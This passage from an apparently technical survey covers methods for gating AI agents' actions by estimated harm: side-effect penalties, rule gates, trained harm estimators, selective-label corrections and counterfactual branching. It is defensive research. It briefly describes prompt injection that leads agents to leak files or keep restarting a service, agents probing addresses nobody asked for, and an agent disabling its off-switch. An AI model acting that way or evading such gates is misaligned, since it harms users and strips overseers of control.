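RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. After a "page not found" error, undefended agents did something unsafe in 83% of runs, such as probing addresses the user had not asked for. RATION reduced this to zero. The percentages reported for this test are all multiples of one twelfth, so the sample may be as small as 12 runs.

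### Penalties for side effects

Formal side-effect penalties reduce an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than the task requires, so nobody has to list harmful actions. Researchers designed them for reinforcement learning, but a gate could use the penalty as a harm score.

The first, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how many states of the world the agent can no longer reach:

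d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′; z) − R(s; z)}

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state to compare it with, and the sum runs over every state z in the set S of all states. R(s; z) is the reachability of z from s, which is 1 if the agent is already in z and 0 if it can never reach z. In the discounted version, it falls with the number of steps needed. As in the formula for counterfactual harm, the maximum ensures that only losses count, but here they are losses of the agent's options rather than of anyone's welfare.

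Suppose a server has two folders that nobody can recreate, one with old backups and one with logs from a finished test. Each folder is either present or gone, so there are four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. After deleting one folder it can reach two, so without discounting the penalty is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. After deleting both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty for deleting the backups applies immediately, before any database failure. But deleting only the logs also incurs a penalty of 0.5, even if nobody will ever need them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, with weights that could come from human feedback.

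The baseline matters as much here as it did for counterfactual harm. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

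This baseline can also fail when doing nothing would cause harm. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but someone has to specify the right default for each task.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals:

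PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), provided that the auxiliary rewards are positive.

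The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, but relative reachability doesn't penalise this because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in their small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares.

The penalty's known failure is that it underestimates delayed effects. Suppose a person will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step looks almost the same as doing nothing, because the agent could still disable it at the second. Turner and colleagues calculate that the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor they used, γ = 0.996. To fix this, they simulate several steps of doing nothing after each option and compare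 the results.

With that change and a perfect model of the environment, the method passed all five gridworld tests. The version without a model failed the off-switch test, and relative reachability failed two tests. Each test checked whether the agent caused a side effect that the designers had chosen, so the tests measured simulated outcomes.

Neither penalty was practical for real agents. Relative reachability requires computing reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), attainable utility preservation requires optimal value functions (the Qᵢ), offers no method for choosing λ to meet a safety target, and gives no guarantee about how often violations occur.

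Overman and Bayati keep the sum of absolute differences but replace each Qᵢ with any score that an overseer gives an action, including a rating from a language model. After each action, λ rises if a violation occurred and falls slightly if not. These updates keep the long-run violation rate at or below a chosen target if the baseline action is always safe and somebody can observe the violations.

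The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with ethical choices. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the agent's average reward was about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell by about a quarter. The violations are harm labels assigned by a language model.

Both original penalties are imperfect stand-ins for counterfactual harm because they track what the agent can still do. An action that hurts someone goes unpenalised if it leaves the agent's options unchanged. For example, relative reachability can penalise a leak of customer data only if the description of a state includes who has seen the data.

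### Five rules for the disk-cleaning agent

Suppose the developer in the backup example writes five rules. The gate applies them in order, and the first match decides.

1. Block any command that changes the live database's folder, `/srv/db`.
2. Run any command that only reads or lists files.
3. Run any deletion of less than 5 gigabytes.
4. Hold any larger deletion for review.
5. Run everything else.

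| Proposed command | Decision | True consequence | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `du -sh /srv/*` | Run (rule 2) | Lists folder sizes, no harm | Yes |
| `rm /srv/db/core.8812` | Block (rule 1) | Deletes an old crash report, no harm | No, false alarm |
| `rm -rf /srv/backups/2025` | Hold (rule 4) | Adds 10 expected hours of work | Yes |
| `rm -rf /srv/backups/2025/01` | Run (rule 3) | Deletes January's backups, adds about 50 minutes | No, if the agent repeats it for each month |
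| `systemctl disable backup.timer` | Run (rule 5) | Stops the nightly backup until someone notices | No, missed harm |
| `rclone copy /srv/backups/2025 archive:` | Run (rule 5) | No harm if `archive` is the company's own storage, a leak of customer records if it belongs to an outsider | Depends on the destination |

The developer can fix each of these errors. If rule 3 counted all deletions in the session, the gate would hold the deletion of February's folder, because each month takes up about 3.3 gigabytes. January's folder would already be gone. Another rule could hold changes to scheduled jobs. Changing rule 5 to hold everything else would catch the last two commands, but also a lot of harmless work.

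The copy command is harder, because `archive` is a label for an address stored in a configuration file. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard for such cases. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. To check this command against the list, the guard would have to look up the address in the configuration file.

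On recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the guard would have held all 29 identifiable attack actions, compared with 18 for a rule that triggers a prompt before every change. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks, since a request that appears only to fetch a page can also send data out. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have triggered 1,904 prompts and the simpler rule 1,895. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a prompt under the guard. The test relied on the benchmarks' attack labels, and no gate stopped any action during the runs.

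### The case for rules

Defenders of rules value them because people can read and argue about them. Kang and colleagues kept their record of inverse actions hand-written so that people could inspect its assumptions, and each refusal identifies the step that cannot be undone. An auditor who disagrees can point to a particular entry in the record.

People can also test a rule and correct it. Waghmare and Sufi had graded saving a commit in Git (a system that tracks versions of files) as restorable, but when they tested this, they found that the documented undo command loses the record of an unfinished merge. Someone can now add that exception to the rule and rerun the test. Correcting a trained estimator usually means collecting more examples and checking that the new version hasn't become worse on other cases.

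A rule also gives the same answer each time. Text that an attacker plants in a web page may persuade an agent to leak a file, but it cannot change the pattern match that checks the transfer. Checking a rule takes almost no compute. RATION takes more because a language model writes some of its rules and the agent sometimes has to reconsider. On the telecom tasks, it increased total token use by a third.

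The main advantage of written rules is that they need no record of past harm. A company that has never lost a database has no examples of what leads to such a loss, but from the first day it uses agents, it can forbid them to delete the last remaining copy of a database.

### What rules miss

People who write rules cannot foresee every action, including harmless ones. Du and colleagues compared RATION with stricter defences on AgentDyn, where agents discover many of the necessary steps only as they go. Tool Filter, which limits the tools available to the agent, let no attack succeed, but the agent completed none of its tasks. Progent, which checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments, let 2.2% of attacks succeed. With Progent and no attack, the agent completed 6.7% of its tasks, compared with 68.3% when it had no defence.

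More precise patterns cannot remove errors caused by missing context. For example, you cannot tell from the command to delete the 2025 backups whether another copy exists. A rule can check this only if its author included that check and the company keeps a reliable list of copies. Otherwise, the rule gives the same score to two identical commands with very different consequences.

Harm can also build up over steps that the rules permit individually. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that restarts a service whenever it finds a planted instruction to do so in a log. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits for such cases, from a sandbox around the program to caps on requests and spending. A limit works only for the quantity it counts and the period it covers. RATION resets its counts for each task, so an agent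 that deleted one month of backups in each of twelve tasks could stay under every threshold.

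## How are estimators trained on judgments and recorded outcomes?

Developers who cannot write a rule for every kind of action can instead train a model on past actions. The model learns to predict how a labeller would judge an action if it is trained on harm labels, or what tends to happen after an action if it is trained on recorded outcomes. The outcome data covers only actions that somebody allowed to run.

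### Learning a labeller's verdict

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a data set of 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which trained annotators graded SAFE, LOW or HIGH. SAFE actions, such as following a link, change nothing lasting. LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects on the user alone. HIGH actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences that may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks.

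The annotators spent up to an hour exploring each site and graded the state-changing actions they found. They ran an action only when they could not otherwise tell what it would do, so many labels are predictions. Everything else on a page was labeled SAFE by default, and three reviewers then checked the data. Posting a public review counts as HIGH, although most reviews hurt nobody. The label therefore reflects the harm an action could cause, and is a poor measure of how much worse off anyone would be than under a default action.

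The model receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the three grades, and it must output the right grade. The usual loss for such a task, the quantity that training reduces, is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

N is the number of labelled actions, yᵢ is the label of action aᵢ on page sᵢ, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that label. If annotators graded 30% of a large group of similar actions as HIGH, the loss for the group is lowest when the model assigns HIGH a probability of 0.3. The output therefore estimates how likely an annotator is to choose HIGH, but it estimates the chance of harm only if the annotators' grades match what happens.

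Developers who want a lower miss rate sometimes count each harmful example w times in the loss. If annotators call an action harmful with probability q, the score that minimizes the loss then rises from q to wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 9, an action that annotators call harmful in 10% of cases gets a score of 0.5. The ranking of the actions stays the same, but the score no longer estimates the probability that annotators call an action harmful.

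Before training, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B graded 37% of the test actions correctly and missed 80% of the HIGH ones. After training on 1,982 actions, it graded 80% correctly and missed 24% of the HIGH ones. The trained model missed 10% of HIGH actions on new websites of a familiar kind, but 33% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Zheng and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

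All these figures measure agreement with labels, but some of the errors come from misjudging what an action will do. Models often graded a "Checkout" button as HIGH because it sounds final, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a world model, which a later section covers. Their trained models output only a grade because the annotators had recorded no reasons to learn from. A reviewer would therefore have to work out why the gate held an action.

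### Near misses under the same label

The labelling instructions determine what a model trained on the labels will predict. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by general models such as GPT-6 Astra, and gave actual and potential harm the same label, HARM. They define potential harm as a situation that has caused no damage yet but probably would if nobody intervened. If a robot carries a cup of water over a laptop, the run counts as harmful even if nothing spills. If the robot should refuse the task, the run counts as harmful once the robot reaches for the dangerous object, even if it then stops.

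Zhu and colleagues argue that separating the two kinds of harm would require judging how close each run came to real damage, which is subjective and leads to inconsistent labels. Merging them also provides more examples, because near misses are usually more common than accidents. But merging changes what a score means. Suppose a robot carries a cup of water over a laptop 100 times and spills it three times. A model fitted to the merged labels would score the next trip near 1, while one fitted only to spills would score it 0.03. Either score is high enough for a sensible gate to require a five-second detour, but the two can lead to opposite decisions when the only alternative is to leave a patient without water.

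Zhu and colleagues used their labels to score test runs, not to train their gates. The gates are prompted judges that send camera images and 13 safety rules to Jev, an existing model that returns a score instead of text. One gate checks the user's request, another checks each proposed action, and a third checks again just before the gripper opens or pours.

In simulation, the share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 18.5% to 1.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, with 276 runs in each condition. The gates may not explain the whole reduction, because the model that planned the robot's movements also received the safety rules, which it did not have in the baseline. A person watched and labeled every run, so these rates show how often people judged executed actions harmful. The physical robot tests used silicone knives and an empty phone shell, so there was no real damage to measure.

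### Learning from what happened next

To learn from outcomes, developers need records of what agents did and what harm followed, in units such as hours of lost work. The quantity to learn is the expected later harm, H(s, a). This is the average total harm from the moment the agent takes action a in state s until the end of the run, assuming that the agent then carries on as usual. It satisfies a recursive equation:

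H(s, a) = E[c(s, a, s′) + H(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action, c is the harm done during the step, and E is the average over everything that could happen. H is zero after the run ends. The later harm is the harm in this step plus the later harm from the next state and action.

Consider an agent that has written a draft containing a customer's private data. At each step it publishes the draft with probability 0.2, redacts the data with probability 0.7, and leaves the draft alone with probability 0.1. Publishing counts as one unit of harm and redacting ends the danger. If h is the chance of eventual harm, then

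h = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × h

so h = 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. The horizon matters little here, since the chance of harm is already 20% within one step and 22% within two.

A model can learn H in two ways. The first labels each step with the total harm that followed it in the same run and fits the model to those totals. The second uses the equation to set a target for each recorded step, which is the harm in that step plus the model's current estimate for the next step. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the target. Starting from an estimate of zero, repeated updates on the draft would give 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222. The second method can use fragments of runs, including ones in which recording stopped while the draft was still waiting. Treating those fragments as harmless would give 0.2, which is too low.

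Many versions multiply H(s′, a′) by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which makes training more stable but gives less weight to harm further in the future. With γ = 0.99 per day, the harm from a database failing a year after its backups were deleted would count for less than 3% of its full amount.

The estimate is also specific to one agent. If an update makes the agent publish with probability 0.05 and redact with probability 0.85, the chance of eventual harm falls to 5.6%. An estimator trained on the old agent's records will give four times that number until somebody retrains it.

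### Calling an operator before a robot fails

Robotics researchers trained estimators of this kind before language-model agents were common. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) taught a robot to call a human operator when it was likely to fail, using a method called *ThriftyDAgger*. Their model estimates Q(s, a), the chance that the robot will complete its task, discounted by how long that takes. They define the risk as 1 − Q(s, a).

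Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, which is 1 if the robot has reached its goal and γ × Q(s′, a′) otherwise. Here a′ is the action the robot itself would choose next, so the model can learn even from steps when the operator had control, because the target still estimates how well the robot would do alone. This works only if the records include actions similar to the robot's own.

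The operator chooses how often the robot may call for help, such as in 1% of time steps, and the threshold is set at the risk level that only 1% of earlier states exceeded. The robot also calls the operator in unfamiliar states. To detect these, several copies of its control policy are trained on different samples of the data and checked for disagreement. Hoque and colleagues added this second trigger because risk estimates are unreliable in states unlike those in the training data.

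After training in a simulator, the robot threaded a ring onto a peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers removed the risk trigger from training. In a study where ten operators each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under the next best methods, and called the operator less often.

Hoque and colleagues say that the estimate only has to separate risky states from the rest. That is true if the threshold depends only on how the states rank, but not if a gate holds anything above a fixed amount of harm. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a Q of 0.37, so its estimated risk (1 − Q) is 0.63 even though it cannot fail. Failure is also a loose substitute for harm, since a robot can miss a peg with a ring without hurting anyone.

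### Counting transitions between named states

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier version Pro2Guard) combines people's judgment about which states are unsafe with recorded evidence about how agents reach them. Experts write yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent has been out of the kitchen for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones.

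A program then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one example, 31 of 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen ended with the stove on, a probability of 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the next state depends only on the present one. Software uses this table to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, much as we did for the draft. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

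Counts from a few runs would give many transitions a probability of zero just because they had not occurred in those runs. Wang and colleagues therefore add one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible. When there is little data, these added observations account for much of the estimate. In the draft example, which has three possible next states, ten recorded steps without a publication would give publishing a probability of 1/13, or 8%. After 1,000 such steps, the probability would be 0.1%.

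The researchers tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o-mini, an older language model. They learned the probabilities from 30 runs per task.

| Response to a warning | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the robot and let it replan | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

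The outcomes were recorded from simulated runs, but experts decided which ones count as unsafe. Stopping the robot at the strict threshold prevented almost all unsafe runs, largely because it kept the robot from completing its tasks. When the robot was warned instead, it still completed most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard always warned before the car broke a traffic rule or crashed. With a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe drives, but the average warning time was under a second in three of the seven scenarios. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gave earlier warnings in three scenarios but caused false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, every safe drive triggered a false alarm. Wang and colleagues call the probabilities well calibrated, but to show that, they would have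 to compare the predicted probabilities with how often violations followed, and early warnings alone aren't enough.

Thirty runs are also far fewer than a statistical guarantee would need. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks to be 95% sure that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the truth. Even that guarantee assumes that the experts' conditions capture everything relevant to the future. If no condition records whether last year's backups still exist, the chain carries no information about their deletion into the next step and cannot connect it to a failure months later.

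### Harm that would have come anyway

Even a perfect estimate of later harm would include harm that the action did not cause, such as the 30-hour outage in the backup example. If the server has a 2% chance of failure, the expected later harm is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 hours for a command that lists files and 0.02 × (30 + 500) = 10.6 hours for the deletion. On a server with a 40% chance of failure, the expected later harm of listing files would be 12 hours. A gate with an 11-hour threshold would therefore allow the deletion on the reliable server but block the file listing on the unreliable one.

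The correction is to estimate the later harm of the default action ā as well, and subtract it:

D(s, a) = H(s, a) − H(s, ā)

This gives 10 hours for the deletion and zero for listing files on either server. It also does not flag a spelling check on the private draft, because the check leaves the chance of publication at 22%, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

The subtraction is right only on average. Suppose the agent could instead pass its drafts to a colleague, who also publishes 22% of them unredacted. The difference is zero, but the colleague may publish some drafts unredacted that the agent would have redacted, and redact others that the agent would have published unredacted. Counterfactual harm counts only the first group. As with the two medical treatments, we can't determine the size of that group from records with one outcome per case.

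Even the average can be wrong if agents took the two actions in different circumstances. If agents mostly deleted backups on servers that had a second copy, deletion will look harmless everywhere unless the records also list which servers had one. Small effects are also hard to detect. If each estimate has an independent error of about one hour, their difference has an error of about 1.4 hours, which is too large to reveal that an action adds half an hour of harm. Rerunning both actions from a snapshot, the subject of the next section, avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

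### The outcomes that a gate prevents

When a gate blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes the same problem in lending, where lenders learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan.

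Annotators can grade an action whether or not it ran, so harm labels do not have this gap. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats human annotations as independent of the decision, unlike outcomes such as a new arrest.

The first section described a gate that stopped 24 of 100 actions and caught four of the five harmful ones. Its outcome records would cover only the other 76 actions, one of which was harmful. A developer who retrains the estimator has three simple ways to treat the 24 blocked actions, and all of them are bad. Leaving them out means the model trains on only one harmful action. Recording them as harmless, since no harm followed, trains the model to treat the most suspicious actions as safe. Recording them all as harmful mislabels the 20 false alarms.

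Test data has the same gap. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, testing credit models only on approved applicants is misleading about their accuracy for all applicants. Similarly, an estimator tested only on actions that the old gate let through could look excellent only because the hard cases are missing.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies models trained on outcomes that an intervention has already improved. Recording an AI agent's blocked actions as harmless would create the same kind of data. The paper's models help a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. The standard model learns from all calls, so if investigations prevent harm, the calls that most needed investigation look low-risk. The alternative learns only from calls that nobody investigated and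 estimates the risk of not investigating.

They first simulated 100,000 cases, so they knew each case's outcome with and without the intervention. The rate of bad outcomes was 17% in the records but would have been 40% with no interventions. The standard model performed better in a conventional test against the recorded outcomes, but the alternative performed better against the true outcomes without intervention.

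They then used over 30,000 real calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Nobody knows the missing outcomes there, so one check was whether the models gave high scores to children whom social workers later placed outside the home. The area under the ROC curve was 0.62 for the alternative model and 0.48 for the standard one, slightly worse than random. At the current rate of investigation, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of these children, while the alternative would have flagged 73% of them for investigation. Social workers decide on placement, so this check compares the models with expert judgment.

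The alternative, which Coston and colleagues call "counterfactual", estimates the risk under only one decision. For a gate, that would be the expected harm if the action runs. To get the harm that the action adds, the gate would still have to subtract the expected harm of the default.

### Letting a few held actions run

The most direct way to collect missing outcomes is to run some of the actions that the gate would normally hold. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes similar earlier work, in which the decision-maker collects missing outcomes through its own choices. A gate could release one in ten held actions at random, as long as the possible loss is small under a written rule, for example because the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.

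Here is an invented month of such a policy.

| Actions | Proposed | Chance of release | Released | Harmful among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 100% | 800 | 4 |
| Suspicious but low-stakes | 200 | 10% | 20 | 3 |

Three of the 20 released actions caused small accidents, which suggests that 15% of the suspicious actions are harmful. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. It is free of selection bias if the released actions were chosen at random and somebody watches long enough for the harm to appear. It applies only to actions that could have been released, so 20 deletions of temporary files can't be used to estimate the harm of deleting a live database.

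### Reweighting the records

Of all released actions in the table, 7 in 820 were harmful, or 0.9%. This understates the danger of the proposed actions, because suspicious ones rarely ran. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each released action as several:

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ Yᵢ / eᵢ

The sum runs over all n proposed actions. Rᵢ is 1 if the gate released action i and 0 if not, Yᵢ is the harm that followed, and eᵢ is the chance of release. Each released suspicious action counts as ten, so the estimate is (4 + 3 × 10)/1,000 = 3.4%. The large weights make the estimate sensitive to single accidents, and one more among the 20 released suspicious actions would have raised it to 4.4%.

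Consistency is one of three assumptions that Coston and colleagues state for such estimates. It requires that the recorded outcome is the outcome of the decision taken, and that the decision in one case does not affect another case. Separate phone calls probably satisfy this. Actions within one agent's run often don't, since deleting January's backups matters more if the agent later deletes February's too. Treating a whole run as one case would help, but would leave far fewer cases.

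Exchangeability requires that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues say that nobody can test this from the data. A gate that chooses at random which actions to release, and logs the probability, meets the requirement by design. If people made the choice, they may have relied on something unrecorded, such as a phone call, and the weights may then be wrong.

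Positivity requires that every case had some chance of going without the intervention, which for a gate means some chance of release. A gate with a fixed threshold violates positivity because it never releases actions above the threshold, and weighting cannot make up for outcomes that never occur. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out cases in which the decision was nearly certain, on the grounds that nobody needs a risk score for them. For an agent's gate, this filter would exclude the actions that could do the most harm.

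Another option is to fit a model m to the released actions and average its predictions over all the proposed ones. This needs no weights, but the model must also be right about the kinds of action that rarely ran. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods:

(1/n) Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / eᵢ) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))]

Xᵢ stands for the recorded features of action i. The formula starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using the weighted errors on released actions.

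Suppose m predicts harm for 0.5% of ordinary actions and 10% of suspicious ones. Its average prediction is 2.4%, which is too low. It predicted two harmful actions among the 20 suspicious releases, but there were three. Multiplying that error of one by the weight of ten adds one percentage point, which raises the estimate to 3.4%. Now suppose m correctly predicts harm for 15% of suspicious actions, but the log wrongly records their chance of release as 20%. Weighting alone would give 1.9%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 3.4% because the model's errors cancel out, so the wrong weight has no effect.

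The estimate is therefore right, given enough data, if the three assumptions hold and either the model or the release probabilities are right. In Coston and colleagues' simulation, this method came closest to the true performance of both models. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimation as the classical methods for labels that are "missing at random", meaning that only recorded features determine which labels are missing.

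De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the records include every relevant factor, because positivity may not hold. They propose filling in some of the missing labels with expert judgment where experts consistently agree. If reviewers have rejected every request to delete a live database, for instance, a developer could label such requests as harmful without waiting for one to go through. However, any mistake that all the reviewers share then becomes part of the training data.

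A test can also use both judgments and outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It applies standard measures to cases where the outcome is certain and compares predictions with experts' guesses where it is uncertain. The developer of a gate could similarly test it against recorded harm for released actions and reviewers' forecasts for blocked ones, and report a separate miss rate for each.

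## How can an action's consequences be compared with those of its alternative?

Records from real use contain only the outcome of the action taken, and no outcome for actions a gate blocked. A developer who can copy the agent's environment can get the missing outcomes by running the action in one copy and the default action in another. Even a command that a gate should always block can run in a copy, because nobody depends on the copy.

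### Branching from a snapshot

For the agent that wants to delete last year's backups, the comparison takes five steps.

1. Just before the command runs, save a snapshot of the server's files and running programs, the agent's conversation so far, and the number of steps it has left.
2. Restore the snapshot, run the deletion, and let the agent and its environment carry on until a fixed horizon. Do this ten times.
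3. Do the same ten times with the default action. Here the agent asks the user, and a simulated user answers.
4. Score the final state of every run by the same rule.
5. Subtract the average score after the default from the average score after the deletion.

Suppose each run simulates a month in which colleagues sometimes ask for a record from last year, and a run counts as harmful if nobody can supply it. Harm occurs in 4 of the 10 runs after the deletion and in 1 of the 10 runs after asking the user, because the simulated user approves the deletion about one time in four. With these invented numbers, the estimated difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This is the average difference D from the previous section, measured directly instead of learned from records.

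### How many runs it takes

With n runs in each branch, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n)

where p₁ is the harm rate after the action and p₀ is the rate after the default. For ten runs each, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so the deletion may make no difference at all. For 100 runs each at the same rates, it runs from about 0.19 to 0.41. Halving the width again would take 400 runs each.

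Rare harm takes far more runs to measure. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 runs, a thousand runs will show no harm 37% of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). A thousand clean runs are therefore weak evidence of safety, and the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Testers need about 23,500 runs in each branch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 2 in 1,000. At five minutes a run, the two branches together would keep one machine busy for more than five months.

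Testers can partly avoid this problem by forcing the rare event. In the original backup example, they can make the database fail in every run, measure the extra work that follows without the backups, and multiply it by the 2% chance of a failure. A handful of runs is enough. But they need a separate estimate of that 2%, and they can only force failures they have thought of.

### Giving both branches the same luck

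Some of the difference between two branches is due to chance. If colleagues happen to ask for old records more often in the runs that follow the deletion, the deletion looks worse than it is. Testers can prevent this by running the branches in pairs with the same random numbers, so that the same colleagues make the same requests in both.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, calculate how much this saves. The variance of the average difference over M pairs is

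(σ(a)² + σ(ā)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(ā)) / M

where σ(a) and σ(ā) are the standard deviations of the outcomes after the action and the default, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair. With unrelated runs, the last term disappears. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ, so with a correlation of 0.9 a tenth as many will do.

Pairing the runs helps less in the backup example. Suppose that whenever harm follows asking, it also follows the deletion in the same pair. The correlation is then about 0.41, and 64 pairs are as informative as 100 unrelated runs in each branch. Ten pairs are still too few. In three of them, harm would follow only the deletion, but even if both actions were equally likely to lead to harm, three pairs with differing outcomes would all favor the same action one time in four.

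Pairing also shows how often the action makes things worse in the same circumstances, which no number of unrelated runs can determine. Yang and colleagues prove that separate outcomes for each action do not determine this frequency, just as the recovery rates did not for the two medical treatments. For the backups, the bounds given earlier would only place the harmed share between 30% and 40% if the runs were unrelated, while the pairs just described give 30%.

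WhatIf is designed for robot arms, which cannot rewind the real world to try a different action. In one example, the arm pushes a red block into a blue one. A world model infers the blocks' mass and friction, and the random disturbance during the push, from how the blocks moved. It then keeps these fixed, replaces the push with another movement, and predicts the result. A planner uses such predictions to reject a new plan if its chance of doing worse than the current plan in the same circumstances is above a set limit. Where a simulator is available, Yang and colleagues propose to clone its state, run the alternative with the same random seed, and train the model to match what happens. They describe experiments to test these proposals but report no results. They also prove that a close fit to recorded outcomes is not enough to show that the model compares actions correctly.

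Language-model agents are harder to pair because once the two branches contain different text, the same random numbers no longer lead to matching choices. Even an exact repeat can produce a different result. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran 99 recorded episodes (complete runs of an agent on a task) with the same model, inputs and seeds. All 99 came out the same when the server used calculation routines whose results don't depend on what other requests it is handling, but only 2 did after a switch to the server's default routines.

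### Training on the differences

Branching is too slow for most live decisions, but a team can branch from many snapshots in advance and fit a model to the results. Each snapshot gives a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a measured difference dᵢ, and training looks for the model f that minimises

Σ (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − dᵢ)²

Each dᵢ is noisy, but the errors average out over similar actions. So with a budget of 1,000 pairs of runs, the team can run one pair from each of 1,000 snapshots, which covers many more situations than running 100 pairs from each of ten snapshots. To check the estimate for one action afterwards, the team still needs many runs of that action.

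A model trained this way learns the average difference. To make it learn counterfactual harm, the team must first replace every negative difference with zero, which badly overstates harm unless both runs in a pair are exposed to the same random events. Suppose that something goes wrong in 30% of runs on an old server, whatever the agent does. If the paired runs are independent, something will go wrong after the action but not after the default in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of pairs, and the model would learn that listing files does harm about one time in five. If the paired runs share the same random events, both end the same way and the measured harm is zero.

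### Vehicles that can always brake

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used paired runs to train simulated vehicles by reinforcement learning. A common method penalises collisions and raises the penalty until the collisions stop. But if some runs start with the vehicle already sliding towards a wall, no policy can prevent every collision, and the penalty rises without limit. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise only the harm that the vehicle's own policy adds to a default policy of braking as hard as possible:

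harm = E[max{0, G − max{0, G′}}]

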